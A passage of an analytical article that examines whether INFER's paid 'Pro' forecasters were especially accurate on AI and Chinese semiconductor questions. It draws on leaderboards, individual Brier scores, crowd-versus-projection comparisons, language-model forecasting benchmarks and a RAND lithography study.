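Both questions also closed before the Pros had started work. The second, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to…* (2020), stopped taking forecasts on 1 April 2021, six days before Foretell introduced its first Pros. Any advantage on it came from people who later became Pros but were forecasting without the stipend, training or teams. The site didn't resolve the question until January 2022, so the result can't have influenced who was chosen. That makes it a cleaner test of choosing people by their past record than anything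 from the later seasons, but INFER published no separate accuracy result for the question.

### The AI leaderboard

The site also kept a leaderboard for AI questions, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* lists its top 20 in September 2024 by total relative Brier score. The forecaster lan led with −0.929 over 21 questions. The forecaster cassandra, who was a Pro in 2022 and the site's top-ranked forecaster that season, was 16th with −0.393 over 19 questions. Twelve of the 20 had forecast on only one question.

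Dividing each total by the number of questions turns the list almost upside down, as these six forecasters show:

| Forecaster | Questions | Total | Rank by total | Average | Rank by average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lan | 21 | −0.929 | 1 | −0.044 | 19 |
| tjc142 | 2 | −0.820 | 2 | −0.410 | 10 |
| Yihui | 1 | −0.764 | 3 | −0.764 | 1 |
| simon | 3 | −0.550 | 8 | −0.183 | 15 |
| cassandra | 19 | −0.393 | 16 | −0.021 | 20 |
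| sanyero | 5 | −0.391 | 17 | −0.078 | 18 |

Ranking by average is no fairer. Yihui scored −0.764 on one question. Because a Brier score can't be below zero, the baseline must have been at least 0.764. On a yes-or-no question, that means the typical forecaster gave the right answer a probability of about 38% or less. Yihui was right when most forecasters were badly wrong, but one question can't show whether that was knowledge or luck. Anyone who made a similarly unusual forecast and was wrong would be far below the top 20.

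Even in the longer records, a single question can supply a large share of a forecaster's total. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists a score of −0.296 for lan on whether Meta's 2023 reports would link a language model to an influence operation, and −0.277 for cassandra on whether Facebook, Twitter or two other services would announce labels for posts that AI might have written. If those questions counted towards the AI topic, they supplied about a third of lan's total and 70% of cassandra's.

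The leaderboard doesn't show who was a Pro, so it can't be used to compare Pros with anyone else. Even if it did, it would be a poor basis for comparison, because it lists only the 20 best totals and leaves out everyone who did badly, Pros included.

### One Pro's scores

INFER identified cassandra as a Pro for 2022, so at least the forecaster's scores on questions about that year came from a Pro. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists more than 180 scores for cassandra. The table gives eight of them, for questions about chips and AI that resolved between April and August 2023.

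| What the question measured in 2022 | Relative Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese chip imports | −0.037 |
| US chip exports to China | −0.028 |
| Chinese imports of chip-making equipment | −0.022 |
| US exports of chip-making equipment to China | +0.054 |
| Migration of AI skills to EU countries | −0.056 |
| US demand for AI skills | +0.185 |
| EU share of work on leading AI projects on GitHub | +0.275 |
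| China's share of work on leading AI projects on GitHub | +0.355 |

On the four chip questions, cassandra beat the baseline slightly, by 0.032 in total, but lost to it by 0.759 on the four AI questions. That loss is large compared with the whole Pro team's 2022 score of −1.04. The two GitHub questions were about shares of the same total, so one mistake may have hurt both forecasts. The site scored all four AI questions on 20 April 2023, about a month after INFER had named cassandra its most accurate forecaster of 2022.

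Eight scores are too few to reveal much about cassandra's skill, and they don't measure the other 85 Pros. Still, they are a reason not to assume that someone with an excellent overall record will also do well on AI.

### Where the crowd could be beaten

A forecaster can beat the crowd by a wide margin only when the crowd is unsure or wrong. The next table covers six resolved questions. The last column gives the Brier score of the final crowd forecast, calculated from the published probabilities. That score is also the most by which anyone could have beaten the crowd forecast that day.

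| Question | Outcome | Crowd's final probability for that outcome | Crowd's Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would the public get GPT-5 in 2023? | No | 98% | 0.001 |
| How many chips would China make in 2022? | 300–400 billion | 91% | 0.012 |
| Would Nvidia be the most valuable company on 31 May 2025? | No | 92% | 0.013 |
| How many Chinese chip makers would face new export controls in 2021? | None | 64% | 0.196 |
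| How much chip-making equipment would China import in 2022? | $35–45 billion | 53% | 0.309 |
| How many dollars' worth of chips would China import in 2022? | Over $410 billion | 36% | 0.611 |

The GPT-5 question came closest to asking about progress in AI, but it was nearly useless for telling good forecasters from bad ones. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) opened in May 2023 and drew 176 forecasters, almost three times the site's average. Any successor to GPT-4 that the public could use counted, whatever its name, but an update such as GPT-4.5 did not. OpenAI did not announce GPT-5 until 7 August 2025, according to the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023). Separate RAND Forecasting Initiative records give two people's scores on the INFER question, +0.000004 and −0.000163.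 Neither record shows whether the person was a Pro, but this makes little difference because even a perfect forecaster could have gained almost nothing at the end.

The question of how many chips China would make in 2022 was easier than it looks. China made 359.4 billion chips in 2021 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *How many integrated circuit (IC) units will China produce in 2022?*, 2022) and 324.2 billion in 2022 (Che, *China's IC output grew 6.9% in 2023, defying weaker customer demand*, 2024), a fall of about 10%. In November 2022, INFER alerted government readers to a predicted drop. But the correct range was 300 to 400 billion, so someone who expected no change would also have picked it. China published output every month, and the question stayed open until the end of December, by which time forecasters could add up most of the year's output.

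The Nvidia question gave forecasters more room to beat the crowd, because the crowd's forecast changed. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a page from one user's account, shows that it rose from 16% on 1 September 2024 to 34% about three months later. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *On 31 May 2025, will Nvidia be the world's most valuable company* ended with the crowd at 8%. The user had last entered 19%, which scored 0.159 a day better than the crowd when the crowd was at 34%. If the user never updated, the same forecast scored 0.059 a day worse than the crowd once the crowd reached 8%.

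Forecasters had the most room to improve on the crowd in the trade questions. On the chip question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports…* (2021), the crowd gave its highest probability, 40%, to the range from $380 billion to $410 billion, but the answer was higher. The crowd's favourite was right on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's matching question about equipment. cassandra's scores on these two import questions, the only ones in its record, were −0.037 and −0.022, which are small gains given how much error the crowd still had at the end.

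INFER's statement about "China & Tech" therefore doesn't show that the Pros knew more about China or technology than about other topics. They could have had their largest margins there because the crowd was unsure on many of the questions. To rule that out, INFER would have had to publish the crowd's error on each topic beside the Pros' margin.

Some of the more technical questions had few forecasters. In 2022 the site asked about MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers run machine-learning programs. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Google score more wins than any other submitter* (2022) had 27 forecasters, and its *How many total unique AI systems will Baidu and Alibaba submit* (2022) had 24. One forecaster in its records scored −0.073 on the first and +0.069 on the second, which almost cancel out. With so few people, a handful of Pros would have made up much of the crowd they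 were compared with.

### The crowd against other forecasts

In March 2021, just before the first Pros started, CSET published *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, which compares the mean forecast of Foretell's crowd on 16 measurable trends with an algorithm's projection from past data. To compare trends measured in different units, CSET divided each error by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For US-China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion with an interval $151 billion wide, the crowd's forecast was $510 billion, and the true figure was $560 billion. The projection's error was therefore 75/151, or 0.5, and the crowd's was 50/151, or 0.3.

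CSET published two versions of the results. On its own website, the crowd's average error is 0.34, and the projection's is given as both 0.56 and 0.55. The crowd was more accurate than the projection on eight measures, less accurate on three and tied on five. On the Foretell site, the errors are 0.28 and 0.54, with nine wins, two losses and five ties for the crowd. The versions also differ on Defense Department contracts for AI. In one, the crowd expected spending well above the projection, but it came in below. In the other, spending was above the projection, about where the crowd had put it. CSET doesn't explain the difference, but revised data would account for it.

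The Foretell version lists every measure, and nine of the 16 concern AI, including AI publications, machine-learning jobs and funding for facial recognition companies. The crowd's average error on those nine works out to 0.26, compared with 0.46 for the projection. (The projection's average uses 0.9 for one error printed as 0.5, an apparent misprint, because 0.9 fits both the actual result and CSET's overall average.) The crowd's largest error on an AI measure was for negative news coverage of facial recognition, which it expected to stay close to its trend but which fell.

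About a third of the crowd's overall lead came from a single measure, the share of software jobs that allowed remote work. A projection from past job postings could hardly have accounted for the pandemic. CSET warned that the sample was small and that some forecasters might have seen part of the data before answering, although its checks with earlier forecasts didn't materially change the result. The result suggests that Foretell chose its Pros from a crowd that already knew something about AI trends, but it can't show whether the Pros knew more than the rest of the crowd.

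Researchers have also used the site's questions to test language models. *ForecastBench: A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) took questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative and three other platforms. It compared the models with its own recruits, who were members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), rather than with INFER's Pros. The superforecasters were more accurate than the public. The best models of the time, now long superseded, did about as well as the public's median forecast and significantly worse than the superforecasters'.

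Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a language-model system that searched for information and combined several predictions. On average, the system came close to the accuracy of crowd forecasts on competitive forecasting platforms, and in some settings it did better. That average combines INFER's crowd forecasts, which included the Pros' forecasts, with those of other platforms. Neither study measures the Pros' accuracy separately.

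### Experts and the crowd on Chinese lithography

RAND ran one comparison of its own on a semiconductor topic. In autumn 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative posed questions about photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV ArFi photolithography machines* (2024) covered machines using deep ultraviolet light that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* covered more advanced machines using extreme ultraviolet light, with a deadline of 2030. The researchers planned to compare the crowd with RAND analysts, according to an interview on the initiative's site.

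RAND published the comparison in *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, which compares the crowd with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, sees the group's answers and revises. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), in a summary of the report dated 7 May 2026, the experts were slightly more accurate.

By that date only the first deadline had passed. If RAND judged accuracy by these questions, the result rests on one outcome, which isn't enough to establish which group forecasts better. Suppose one group had said 5% and the other 10%. If no such machine appeared, the first group would have scored better, with 0.005 against 0.02, but if one had appeared, the second group would have scored better.

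The comparison was also with the whole crowd, and the Pros probably supplied many of the crowd's forecasts, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative assigned them priority topics each month in 2024. The site did not score either question, so neither affected the Pros' season total. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* calls the initiative's lithography forecasts useful but sensitive to wording, and criticises their lack of detailed reasoning and data.

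### What the archive preserves

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive contains the leaderboards, along with the outcome and crowd forecast history for each of the 298 scored questions. Another 111 questions were never scored. The total of 409 is lower than the sum of the operators' yearly counts, so the number of AI questions in the archive may not match the number that the Pros answered.

Anyone could use these records to score the crowd's forecasts on the AI and semiconductor questions for each day a question was open. They could also check whether events the crowd called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time.

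Nobody can do the same for the Pros, because a Pro-only forecast requires each Pro's probability on each day, and the archive's question pages show only the combined crowd forecast. The Pros' average can't be calculated from that forecast without the public's average and the Pros' share of the forecasters, which are also missing. The season leaderboards don't help, because they combine every topic.

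Saved copies of old profile pages, like cassandra's, are a partial substitute because they list a forecaster's score on each question. Someone with a list of Pros could collect the surviving pages and average the scores on AI questions to see how those individual Pros did against the baseline. RAND or Cultivate Labs would need the original database, if either kept it, to find out how accurate the Pros' combined forecast was.
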